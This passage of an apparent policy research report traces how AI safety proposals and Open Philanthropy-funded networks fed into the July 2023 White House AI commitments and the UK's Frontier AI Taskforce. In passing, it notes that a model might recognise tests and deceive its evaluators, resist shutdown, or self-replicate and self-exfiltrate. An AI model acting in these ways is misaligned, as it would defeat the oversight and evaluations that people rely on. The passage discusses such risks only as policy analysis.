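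Clark's position is the strongest hint of a link between this writing and the commitments. He was the Anthropic author of the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, which called for dangerous-capability tests and outside audits, and he opposed licensing. The July commitments also included testing by independent experts and left out licensing. But nobody has reported that Clark negotiated them, and the spring survey by Schuett and colleagues suggests that many people at the companies held similar views.

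The evidence for this route is moderate. Politico and Buchanan both establish that the companies helped write the text, and the papers' authorship establishes that the companies had the proposals in-house. No published source shows a co-author working on the commitments. The best support is the unusual mention of self-replication, which fits the Alignment Research Center's work with OpenAI and Anthropic. However, Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the promise to publish reports on each system's testing and limits was a big idea from civil society, and he credited no safety researcher with any of the other promises.

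### Open Philanthropy's network

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation into the money and staff that Open Philanthropy had put into American policymaking.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million | before its 2019 launch | founding support |
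| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | further support |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | nearly $3 million | 2022 | first group of fellows |
| RAND, a policy research organisation | $5.5 million | April 2023 | risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | biosecurity |

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both RAND grants at his discretion. He had been CSET's founding director and had then overseen policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House.

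Horizon places people with technical knowledge in government and think tanks and pays their salaries. Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three Senate lieutenants on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on House and Senate committees.

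Politico also obtained an email that Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, had sent on 19 April 2023 to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed licensing proposal, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Muehlhauser, who had ties to the same funder as Alstott, had published his own case for licences two days earlier. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished, and that funders could not influence RAND's analysis.

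Clark's tweet is some evidence that the network did not share a single policy. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, yet Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed the policy that the RAND researcher was promoting to Congress.

Politico's investigation is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's money reached congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, and that some of the people it supported promoted licensing there. The investigation does not show who wrote the July commitments, and it identifies no Horizon fellow in Reed's office and no funded researcher who took part in the talks.

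Buchanan is the best link to the White House itself. He was a senior fellow at CSET before he joined the government, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an interview with him. Matheny and Alstott had also worked in the Biden White House, so people at RAND had former colleagues there. But Buchanan was at Harvard writing about machine learning for policymakers several years before he joined CSET, so his interest in the subject predates his connection to this funder.

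Another grantee, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), commented on the commitments only after the announcement. Open Philanthropy had funded Paul Scharre's work there. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he wrote that the commitments were a valuable first step that must lead to binding rules.

The evidence that the funded network influenced the July text consists of personal connections and timing, the weakest grade. It is considerably weaker than the evidence for company staff, who at least worked for organisations known to have helped write the text. The two groups could overlap, since Muehlhauser was both a senior official at the funder and a director of a company in the talks, but nobody has shown that he used either position to affect the wording.

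### The dispute over the money

The critics Politico interviewed objected to the network's priorities and methods. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought its focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. She also warned that a licensing regime would entrench the companies able to cope with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written a rival programme, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He feared that Congress would act on AI only once, under the influence of funders whose interests it did not know about.

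Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws or brief members where their backers could gain. He saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. He denied that money was the motive, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his investment in Anthropic back into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said that the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not select applicants for their belief in long-term risks.

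The record supports these replies only in part. In a document that Politico found, last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant. Denying bad motives also does not answer Stretton's objection, because a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it.

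Levine and Raji also disagreed about whom licensing would help. Levine argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and favour small developers, who would be exempt. He is probably right about firms that stay below the threshold, but Raji's argument concerns new firms that want to cross it, which would face costs that the established companies could bear more easily. Clark's objection to picking winners is close to Raji's, although he worked for one of the companies she expected to benefit.

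The dispute returned in November 2025, when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that favoured strict regulation or moratoriums. She estimated that a few donors in the effective altruism movement had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Raji had also criticised this funding, but her complaint was that it distracted Congress from regulating present harms, whereas Sacks wanted the industry to have as little regulation as possible.

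An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks. Sacks's argument was about public opinion and offered nothing new on how the 2023 commitments came about. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, but the gap does not show that donors caused it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers these donors emphasise.

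## The July 2023 commitments compared with the proposals

The wording of the July commitments is better evidence of what happened to the proposals than the money and personal connections behind them. Two of the twelve proposals appear in the text in a form that could still achieve at least part of their purpose. Five appear in a weaker form, and five do not appear.

### What the companies promised

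The first commitment is to red teaming by company staff and outsiders. The companies promised a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" testing regime for all major public releases of new models within the commitments' scope, with "significant attention" to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. They also promised research on interpretability, which means working out how a model reaches its decisions, and on making models harder to misuse.

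The qualifiers let each company decide which releases count as major, and they exempt models that stay inside the company. "Significant attention" does not require any particular experiment. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* that the companies had not specified a common series of tests. Two companies could therefore test for the same danger in different ways, and nobody could compare the results.

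The only firm promise in the information-sharing commitment is that each company will set up or join a forum or similar body that develops shared safety standards. The forum "can" help members exchange information about emerging risks and attempts to get round safeguards, but no company promised to report anything in particular. Companies will also work with governments, civil society and universities "as appropriate".

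Two commitments concern security. Companies promised to treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as core intellectual property, which meant limiting access to staff whose jobs required it, storing the weights in a suitably secure environment and running a programme to detect insider threats. They also promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through new bounties, contests and prizes or by adding AI systems to their existing bug bounty schemes.

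The promise to label AI-generated content covers only sound and images. Companies would develop watermarks or provenance data (a record of where the content came from) and tools to check whether their own system made a particular item. The promise excludes content that people can easily recognise as artificial, such as the default voices of AI assistants. It applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, and the companies set no date for doing so.

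For each significant new public model within scope, the companies promised to publish a report on its safety tests, its limitations and its effects on fairness and bias. They could leave out dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to publish. WilmerHale noted that the companies had not settled how often they would report or in how much detail.

The last two commitments are to prioritise research on societal risks and to develop advanced AI for problems such as climate change and cancer. Neither sets a budget, staffing level or deadline, so an outsider could hardly show that a company had broken either one.

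The White House also released a shorter fact sheet, which CNAS reprinted with comments from its researchers. In three places the fact sheet is broader than the full text:

- In the fact sheet, companies test their systems before release. The detailed commitment sets no time for the tests, although the introduction describes testing before release as a duty.
- The fact sheet has companies release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". The full text has no rule about deliberate release.
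- The fact sheet refers to AI-generated content in general, whereas the full text leaves out writing. Caleb Withers of CNAS called this a missed opportunity, because the most powerful systems of the day worked mainly with text.

Paul Scharre of CNAS thought the line about deliberate release left "a gaping hole" in the commitments. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model that same week, and a version without safeguards appeared online within a day. Ee and O'Brien made a similar criticism in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a GovAI blog post, and suggested that the companies had not reached a consensus because Meta favoured open release and most of the others did not. Tim Fist of CNAS commented on their draft, so the two think tanks' criticisms are not fully independent.

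### Which models the promises covered

Five of the eight commitments (red teaming, weight security, bounties, labels and public reports) depend on the scope clause, which covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The other three do not concern particular models, so they applied immediately.

Because the clause excludes existing models, OpenAI made no promise in July to red-team GPT-4, publish a report on it, reward people who found its flaws or protect its weights, and Anthropic made none of these promises about Claude 2. The security omission is the strangest, since GPT-4 was the strongest model on the market and an obvious target for theft.

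The exclusion probably changed little for GPT-4. OpenAI had already commissioned red teaming, published a system card and, according to Schuett and colleagues, announced a bug bounty programme. It also had a financial reason to guard the weights, because training a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars, as Fist pointed out.

The clause mattered more for later models that fell short of the frontier. If Anthropic had next released a model better than Claude 2 but slightly weaker than GPT-4, the commitments would not have required red teaming, even though it would have been the most capable model Anthropic had sold. The word "overall" also excludes a specialised system with one dangerous skill. Withers gave the example of researchers who had reversed an AI drug-discovery tool to search for poisons and found thousands of potential chemical weapons. Fist thought voluntary promises about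 such narrow systems would be nearly impossible to secure, because far more organisations can build them.

The promise on labels has the same problem. Bruce Reed had heard warnings that spring about AI mimicking people's voices, but the scope clause, which names DALL-E 2 as the standard for images, gives no example for sound. A specialised voice-cloning tool would not be more powerful overall than GPT-4, so a company could argue that it had not promised to label the tool's output.

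"Current" could refer to July 2023 or move with the industry. If it refers to July 2023, the commitments cover every later model more powerful than about the level of GPT-4, including models well behind the leaders. If it moves with the industry, they cover only models more powerful than any that already exist. The phrase "currently released models", followed by a list of products, favours the fixed date. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), took the clause to cover only the next generation of models, which fits either meaning.

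The White House also gave no way to measure whether one model is more powerful than another. Muehlhauser had suggested a simpler test for his proposed export controls, based on the computing power used in training, with a threshold of perhaps the amount $1 billion could buy in 2023. Shevlane and colleagues had defined the frontier more loosely than the White House, including models close to the most capable ones if they differed from existing models in scale, design or mix of abilities. A new model that roughly matched GPT-4 could be a frontier model under their definition and still fall outside the commitments.

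The eight companies that joined in September accepted a version with the same eight headings as July's but a different threshold. This version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers new models more advanced than any the company itself had produced. Cohere would therefore have to test a new model that beat its own previous best, even if the model was much weaker than GPT-4. Under the July text, Anthropic would not have to test such a model. The likely reason for the change is that the July clause would have covered few models, if any, from companies such as Adobe.

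The September text is softer in other respects. Companies need to address the five red-teaming subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and must red-team and share information in ways that comply with privacy law, other regulations and their contracts. Under it, companies also have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Nobody appears to have reported whether the companies or the officials wanted these changes.

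### How long the promises last

The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The commitments include no fixed end date or withdrawal procedure. OpenAI published the duration and scope clauses on its own website, in *Moving AI governance forward*, so the promise appeared under the company's name as well as the government's.

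The clause does not specify which country's regulations would end the promises. The White House presumably meant American ones, since it described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, but a company could argue that a European law was enough. The clause also does not specify what happens if a law covers only one of the eight subjects. If a law covered watermarks, for example, a company could reasonably treat its promise on labels as finished, but it would have little reason to stop red teaming.

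The duration clause matters less than the lack of enforcement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) observed in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the White House had given no method for holding the companies accountable. Its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, called for enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators. Fist wanted companies to be able to prove that they had met particular commitments, especially on security, where a measure on paper can fall well short of what would stop a thief.

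### The twelve proposals and their verdicts

The table gives the nearest wording in the July text for each of the twelve proposals. A proposal counts as kept if the text includes the parts needed to make it work, weakened if it appears without them, and dropped if it is absent.

| Proposal | Nearest words in the July text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous-capability evaluations | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks"; "Cyber capabilities" | Kept |
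| 2. Outside evaluators with real access | "drawing on independent domain experts" | Weakened |
| 3. Tests for self-replication and loss of control | "self-replicate" | Kept for self-replication, dropped for loss of control |
| 4. Capability thresholds with safeguards fixed in advance | None | Dropped |
| 5. A pause if safeguards are missing | None; "fitness for deployment" is closest | Dropped |
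| 6. Security for model weights | "core intellectual property" | Weakened |
| 7. Notice to government before and during training | None; "engage closely with governments" is closest | Dropped |
| 8. Incident reporting | "emerging risks and threats" | Weakened |
| 9. Licensing | None | Dropped |
| 10. Tracking of chips and large computing clusters | None | Dropped |
| 11. Alignment research | "advancing ongoing research in AI safety" | Weakened |
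| 12. Agreements among developers to ease the race | "shared standards and best practices" | Weakened |

The verdict on dangerous-capability evaluations is generous, because Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests during training as well as around release, and the commitments cover only public releases. But companies promised to examine whether new models could help with weapons and hacking, which is the core of the proposal. Testing during training was valuable largely because it gave a developer the chance to pause, so its absence is better counted against the fifth proposal.

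The five red-teaming subjects in the commitments clearly include only three of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues wanted tested: hacking, weapons and self-replication. They leave out deception, persuasion, political strategy, long-range planning, building AI systems and situational awareness. Omitting deception and situational awareness could undermine the tests themselves, because a model that can recognise a test and deceive its testers might behave well only while they are watching. The commitments also omit the other half of Shevlane and colleagues' scheme, which was to test whether a model is inclined to cause harm, for example by resisting shutdown.

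The commitments reduce outside evaluation to "independent domain experts" whom the company will draw on. The company chooses the experts, decides what they see and need not publish their separate findings. Shevlane and colleagues had wanted independent auditors to judge whether a model was safe to deploy. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the experts might test an early version of a model that changed before release. This had already happened with GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center tested early versions, which it could not fine-tune, and did not have the version that OpenAI released.

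The White House commitments include weight security but lack the main feature of the earlier proposal. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky had asked for more security than business alone would require. The July text sets a commercial standard, protection against insiders consistent with what a company gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", which might not stop a foreign intelligence service. Muehlhauser's proposal also covered weights during training, and the commitment may too, since it applies to all unreleased weights of models in scope.

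The forum is all that remains in the commitments of the proposals for incident reporting and cooperation between developers. Muehlhauser had wanted compulsory incident reports to a regulator, whereas the commitments let companies discuss threats with one another if their forum arranges it. Amazon, Meta and Inflection signed the commitments but were not founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, which the other four signatories announced five days later. Ee and O'Brien thought that White House support for sharing information might ease companies' fears of antitrust law, but this support fell well short of the exemption Muehlhauser had proposed.

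The companies promised research on safety, interpretability and resistance to misuse, but their commitment does not use the word "alignment". Interpretability could help with alignment, because researchers who understood a model's decisions might notice that it was pursuing the wrong goal. However, the commitment sets no minimum for spending or staffing, whereas 51 specialists had given a mean rating of 1.7 out of 2 to the idea that a significant fraction of a company's employees should work on safety and alignment.

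The commitments include almost nothing from the proposals on thresholds and pauses. The companies promised to report the adversarial testing they did to evaluate a model's "fitness for deployment", which suggests that a model could fail, but the text sets no standard for failing and no consequence. Ee and O'Brien thought it natural to assume that test results would affect release decisions, but they found no process for this, such as a rule that senior staff must see the results before release. A company could therefore find that its model helps people make weapons, report the finding as far as was responsible, release the model and still have done everything it promised.

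### Where the self-replication line came from

Self-replication is the most distinctive sign of safety research in the commitments, and OpenAI had discussed it publicly before July. In March 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* described a preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center of the model's ability to "autonomously replicate" and gather resources, a risk that OpenAI called speculative. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. A model self-exfiltrates when it copies itself out of the developer's computers.

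Altman spoke twelve days after the White House had asked his company and three others for ideas, and nine weeks before the commitments. He used an unusual verb that also appears in the July text. Officials could have picked it up from him, from his staff during the talks or from press coverage of the hearing.

This gives the line another immediate source, though the idea probably has the same origin. OpenAI had a general interest in whether models would seek power, and the Alignment Research Center tested one form of this, replication. An early version of METR's home page shows that Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky both advised the project while its staff were still deciding whether to develop safety standards. The idea can therefore be traced through documents from researchers close to the funder to OpenAI, and from OpenAI's chief executive to a public hearing. Only the last step, from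 OpenAI to the White House draft, is an inference.

Someone in government could have thought of self-replication independently. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, and an official who worked on cybersecurity might have asked whether an AI model could do the same. This is less likely than the OpenAI route, because the July text lists self-replication separately from hacking and describes it as a capacity of the model itself, which is how the Alignment Research Center had approached it.

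### Measures with other sources

Other parts of the commitments that resemble safety proposals have a weaker connection to the researchers, because officials were already worried about biological and cyber risks. Ee and O'Brien reported that senior cybersecurity officials had warned about attackers using future models, and that two senators had proposed legislation to examine whether AI could help people make bioweapons. Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency, was among those who had warned that China or other adversaries might steal American models. The government had also given the leading companies security briefings, according to the White House adviser Anne Neuberger. The commitments on these subjects match the proposals but would probably have existed without them.

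Company practice is another shared source. Schuett and colleagues took many of their 50 survey statements from what AI companies already did or planned to do, and described red teaming as common practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A survey statement and a White House commitment may therefore agree because both describe the same companies' practices. The survey also included bug bounties, which software companies already ran. Limits on staff access and programmes against insider threats are normal ways to protect trade secrets.

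The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, issued its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance on identifying and managing risks, including those to security, privacy and fairness. It is the only outside document named in the commitments, which cite it as an example of the standards that a forum could develop or adopt. This is good evidence that officials had it in mind. The framework is also partly connected to the safety researchers' work. Schuett and colleagues noted that Barrett and others had already suggested how it could address catastrophic risks.

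The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is a likely source for the commitments on bias and privacy. The White House science office published it in October 2022 with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated systems. Under the first principle, the Blueprint called for pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, with results made public where possible. The White House had therefore favoured outside testing and public reports before any of the moderates' 2023 texts appeared. The Blueprint did not mention self-replication or the theft of model weights, so it cannot explain the commitments most specific to frontier models.

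Biden had also signed an executive order in February 2023 that told agencies to root out bias in new technologies, and Vice President Harris had met civil rights leaders in July. Those events fit the commitment on societal research better than anything Karnofsky or Muehlhauser wrote. Karnofsky had been sceptical of some measures of this kind, writing on Cold Takes that restricting models to stop people producing misleading images or pornography was not a key way to reduce the risks he cared about.

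The promise on labels probably came more from Reed's worry about scams. The commitment to apply AI to climate change, cancer and education has even less to do with safety research. The White House wanted to show AI's benefits as well as its risks, and the companies got a promise they could keep by continuing to build and sell advanced systems.

### Why five proposals are missing

Legal limits are a good explanation for the absence of licensing and chip tracking, which no company can adopt alone. The United States was also already regulating chips separately, having restricted exports of the most advanced ones in October 2022. When the commitments came out, Fist was already discussing press reports that a coming executive order would include new export controls for AI. The omission of chips from the voluntary commitments is therefore poor evidence that officials rejected chip tracking.

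Legal limits explain much less about the other three proposals. Any company could have promised to tell the government about a large training run, name a dangerous ability in advance or withhold a model that failed its tests. Antitrust law does not prevent a single company from delaying its own product, though it might have complicated a joint pause by competitors.

The negotiators had eleven weeks, and nobody had yet published a complete set of thresholds with matching safeguards, which may be why the commitments contain no detailed thresholds. But lack of time does not explain why they also omit a simpler promise, such as not releasing a model until the company had reduced any serious danger that its tests revealed. Karnofsky had published his sentence with two blanks five months earlier, and each company could have promised to fill in the blanks later.

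The disagreement between Karnofsky and Muehlhauser helps explain why the commitments did not include licensing. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing could overburden developers of present-day systems but might become justified if models began to seriously threaten public safety. They considered requiring a licence to develop a model as well as one to deploy it, because a model could leak or be stolen before deployment. These writers had no agreed scheme that an official could have put to the companies.

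The July 2023 commitments mention neither pausing nor notifying the government, and company staff had been less supportive of notification in the survey. There was much less disagreement about pausing, so company interest is a more plausible explanation for its omission. A company that paused could lose its lead over competitors, and notifying the government would give officials a chance to object. A company that broke a published promise could also have it used against it in a lawsuit.

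The survey only partly supports this explanation. Company staff were slightly more favourable than academics and civil society groups to giving independent researchers access to deployed models, with a mean of 1.4 against 1.0 and 0.8. They were also keener on letting rival companies' researchers examine their models. If the respondents had written the commitments, the terms for outside access might have been stronger. Executives and lawyers may have been more cautious than the researchers and policy staff whom Schuett and colleagues knew.

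Companies did not oppose every demanding measure in public. Microsoft and OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, although that support may not have been firm. When Altman next testified to Congress, in May 2025, he warned against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI development, according to Fortune (2025). It is also easier for a company to support a future law than to promise to hold back its own next model.

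Thresholds and pauses are the hardest omissions to excuse, because companies could have adopted both without new legislation, and Karnofsky had recommended them in the same non-binding form the White House used. The commitments most likely left them out because companies were reluctant and the idea was unfinished. However, no published account shows that anyone raised thresholds in the talks, so the companies may never have had to refuse them.

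## How safety researchers reached the UK government, March to October 2023

In March 2023 the British government briefly mentioned existential risk from AI in a long paper about regulation. By September it had a £100 million taskforce to test the most capable models and was preparing an international summit on them. It published the names of many of the people it appointed, so the role of safety researchers is easier to trace in London than in Washington. Much less is on record about who wrote the nine safety processes published on 27 October.

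### The March white paper

On 29 March, the UK government published a white paper proposing that existing regulators apply common principles to AI in their own sectors, while a central team looked for risks that fell between their remits. A box on risk assessment said the team would also monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. The same box said that a "pro-innovation" government must tolerate some risk. Officials thought it "premature" to regulate foundation models, the general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many tasks, because doing so might stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI.

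Two ideas in the white paper were nevertheless similar to some of the twelve proposals. Officials suggested monitoring the computing power that developers use to train large language models, possibly with a legal duty to report models over a certain size. They also planned to learn how other industries record failures and near misses. Muehlhauser's list included both incident reports and tracking of computing power, but it came out nearly three weeks after the white paper, so it cannot have been the source of these ideas.

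The reporting duty may have come from people close to Muehlhauser's circle. *Response AI regulation white paper*, by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, pointed out that the government had cited a paper by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark on how governments should monitor AI development. The government had also cited a report on malicious uses of AI, whose many authors included Clark, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ben Garfinkel of GovAI. The citations show that officials knew this work before the alarm of that spring, but not that the reporting duty came from it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed an AI programme that CSER shared with another Cambridge centre, welcomed the reporting idea and the line on existential risk, and looked forward to advising the government on its new central functions.

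### A fund for adoption becomes a fund for safety

In April the Financial Times published an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI. As summarised in Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he warned that "God-like AI" might escape human control and make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He asked companies to slow the race, spend more on alignment, cooperate with one another and accept some government oversight. Karnofsky had already made most of these requests. *FT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the essay for getting much right. Many members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, treat AI as one of the gravest dangers. The praise shows that they agreed with Hogarth, but he may have reached his view without them.

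On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it had first mentioned in March and modelled on the taskforce that bought Covid vaccines. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into infrastructure and purchases for public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" British capabilities and wide adoption of the technology, aims that had little to do with Hogarth's fears. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, did call safety the greatest capability Britain could develop, but her reason was that the public and businesses needed to trust the systems before they would use them.

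On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* reported that Sunak had never publicly acknowledged such a threat before. The four also discussed voluntary actions the companies were considering. The White House had asked the same companies for ideas less than three weeks earlier, so Sunak's officials probably heard something about the American plans at or around this meeting.

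Sunak announced the summit in June. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) linked the announcement to a "state of panic" among policymakers after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. In the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), on 12 June, Sunak said the £100 million was more than any other government was dedicating to AI safety, though seven weeks earlier his government had presented the same money chiefly as an investment in AI adoption. Around this time, the law firm Ropes & Gray relayed reports in *Is the UK's approach to AI regulation evolving* that Sunak was increasingly worried about advanced AI and apparently leaning towards revising the white paper's proposals.

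In the same speech Sunak said that the three companies would give the taskforce early or priority access to their models so that it could build better evaluations. This promise went further on outside testing than anything in the White House commitments, under which each company chose its own experts. But Sunak did not explain what "access" included, which mattered because the Alignment Research Center had been unable to fine-tune GPT-4 when it tested the model. He also did not say that any company would wait for the taskforce's results before releasing a model.

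On 18 June the government made Hogarth chair of the taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, praised his commercial experience and industry connections but did not mention the essay. The taskforce would now concentrate on safety research before the summit and contribute to work on international standards.

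By the time Hogarth took the job, Sunak had already acknowledged existential threats, announced the summit and redescribed the £100 million, so the appointment cannot have caused those decisions. Hogarth's essay might have influenced Sunak or his advisers earlier, but the only evidence for this is its timing. The appointment is better evidence that ministers had already moved towards Hogarth's view, or at least did not mind it. It also gave Hogarth, who wanted to slow the AI race, a budget, staff and the authority to set priorities.

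On 24 August 2023 the government chose Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, for talks on safety "at the frontier of AI technology". On 7 September it renamed Hogarth's group the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a ministerial statement to Parliament, it said the new name acknowledged the group's role in evaluating systems that could pose significant risks to public safety and global security. Sunak had spoken of "frontier labs" on 12 June, before *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, came out in July. The White House and the companies' Frontier Model Forum also used the word that month, so the taskforce's use of it may not have come from the paper.

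### Who carried the ideas

When Hogarth arrived, his department had about 1,500 civil servants. The only AI researcher among them was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. Hogarth credited him in the Taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) with having "materially influenced" many British efforts to invest in frontier AI safety. Hogarth was in a position to know, but his praise is unspecific and concerns investment, so it isn't evidence about the wording of the nine processes.

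Matt Clifford had a longer official role than Hogarth. He was a co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and chair of ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. From April, he advised ministers on setting up the taskforce while they looked for someone to chair it. He later became one of the prime minister's representatives for the summit and vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. These posts put him close to each of the main decisions, but they aren't evidence of what he advised, and he had not written any of the proposals.

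The links to earlier safety writing are clearest among the people and groups the taskforce brought in.

| Person or group | Part in the government's work | Link to earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board member; reviewer of the government's risk paper | Founded the Alignment Research Center; co-author with Shevlane |
| ARC Evals | Partner for assessing risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit | Tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-replication; Karnofsky had advised it |
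| Jeff Alstott and colleagues at RAND | Worked with the taskforce on the same programme | Alstott had sent a licensing proposal to congressional staff in April |
| Divya Siddarth | On secondment to help develop tests of social effects | Co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation* |
| Jade Leung | Recruited from OpenAI by the end of October | Co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation* |

ARC Evals is the most direct documented link between Open Philanthropy's circle and the British government. Once the taskforce had asked ARC Evals staff to work on risks from future models, officials could learn about self-replication tests from the people who knew most about them and did not need the White House list for that. The partnership became public on 7 September, seven weeks before the nine processes were published.

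The taskforce also recruited people with other interests. Three of the seven initial members of its advisory board were national security officials, including the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Another member was Helen Stokes-Lampard, a senior family doctor. The security company Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks, and Siddarth's organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, wanted public purposes to direct technology. In October, the taskforce hired Leung and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms, according to its second report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Leung's influence lasted longer than Chowdhury's, since the AI Security Institute later made her its chief technology officer.

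GovAI and CLTR tried to influence officials more directly. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) describes its "extensive advice" to British policymakers, which included the memos and secondments already mentioned. GovAI also reported sharing the survey by Schuett and colleagues widely with policymakers in Britain and the European Union. If so, officials could have known that 51 specialists overwhelmingly supported dangerous-capability tests and pauses. Garfinkel and his colleague Lennart Heim also published advice on what the summit should try to achieve.

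CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), a response to the white paper, welcomed the government's recognition that foundation models might need different rules from AI built for a single sector. CLTR also presented *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Whittlestone had co-written, at No. 10 Downing Street. The presentation is good evidence that people around the prime minister heard the argument, but they seem to have accepted only part of it, because Anderljung and colleagues wanted binding standards and the October list only offered options.

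CLTR announced Whittlestone's secondment too late for it to count here, but her publications, the evidence to the department and the Downing Street presentation show that she reached officials before the list came out.

### Who drafted the nine processes

The government published the nine processes without naming the officials who wrote them. In September, ministers had made agreeing on measures for individual organisations one of the summit's objectives, so the government needed a text on company practice by the end of October. The text most likely came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the taskforce. Hogarth's September report covered researchers, partners, computing power and access to models but did not mention a guide to company practice, so civil servants outside the taskforce may have led the work.

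CLTR's statement that it contributed to and reviewed parts of the text is still the best evidence of outside involvement, and a GovAI blog post makes part of that statement more believable. In the post, published before the summit, Whittlestone and Nikhil Mulani set out a proposal for an information-sharing regime for foundation models in Britain. Information sharing is one of the subjects CLTR said it had worked on, and the think tank also had contacts in the department relevant to that part of the document. Without a draft or an official's confirmation, nobody can tell how much CLTR wrote and how much it only commented on.

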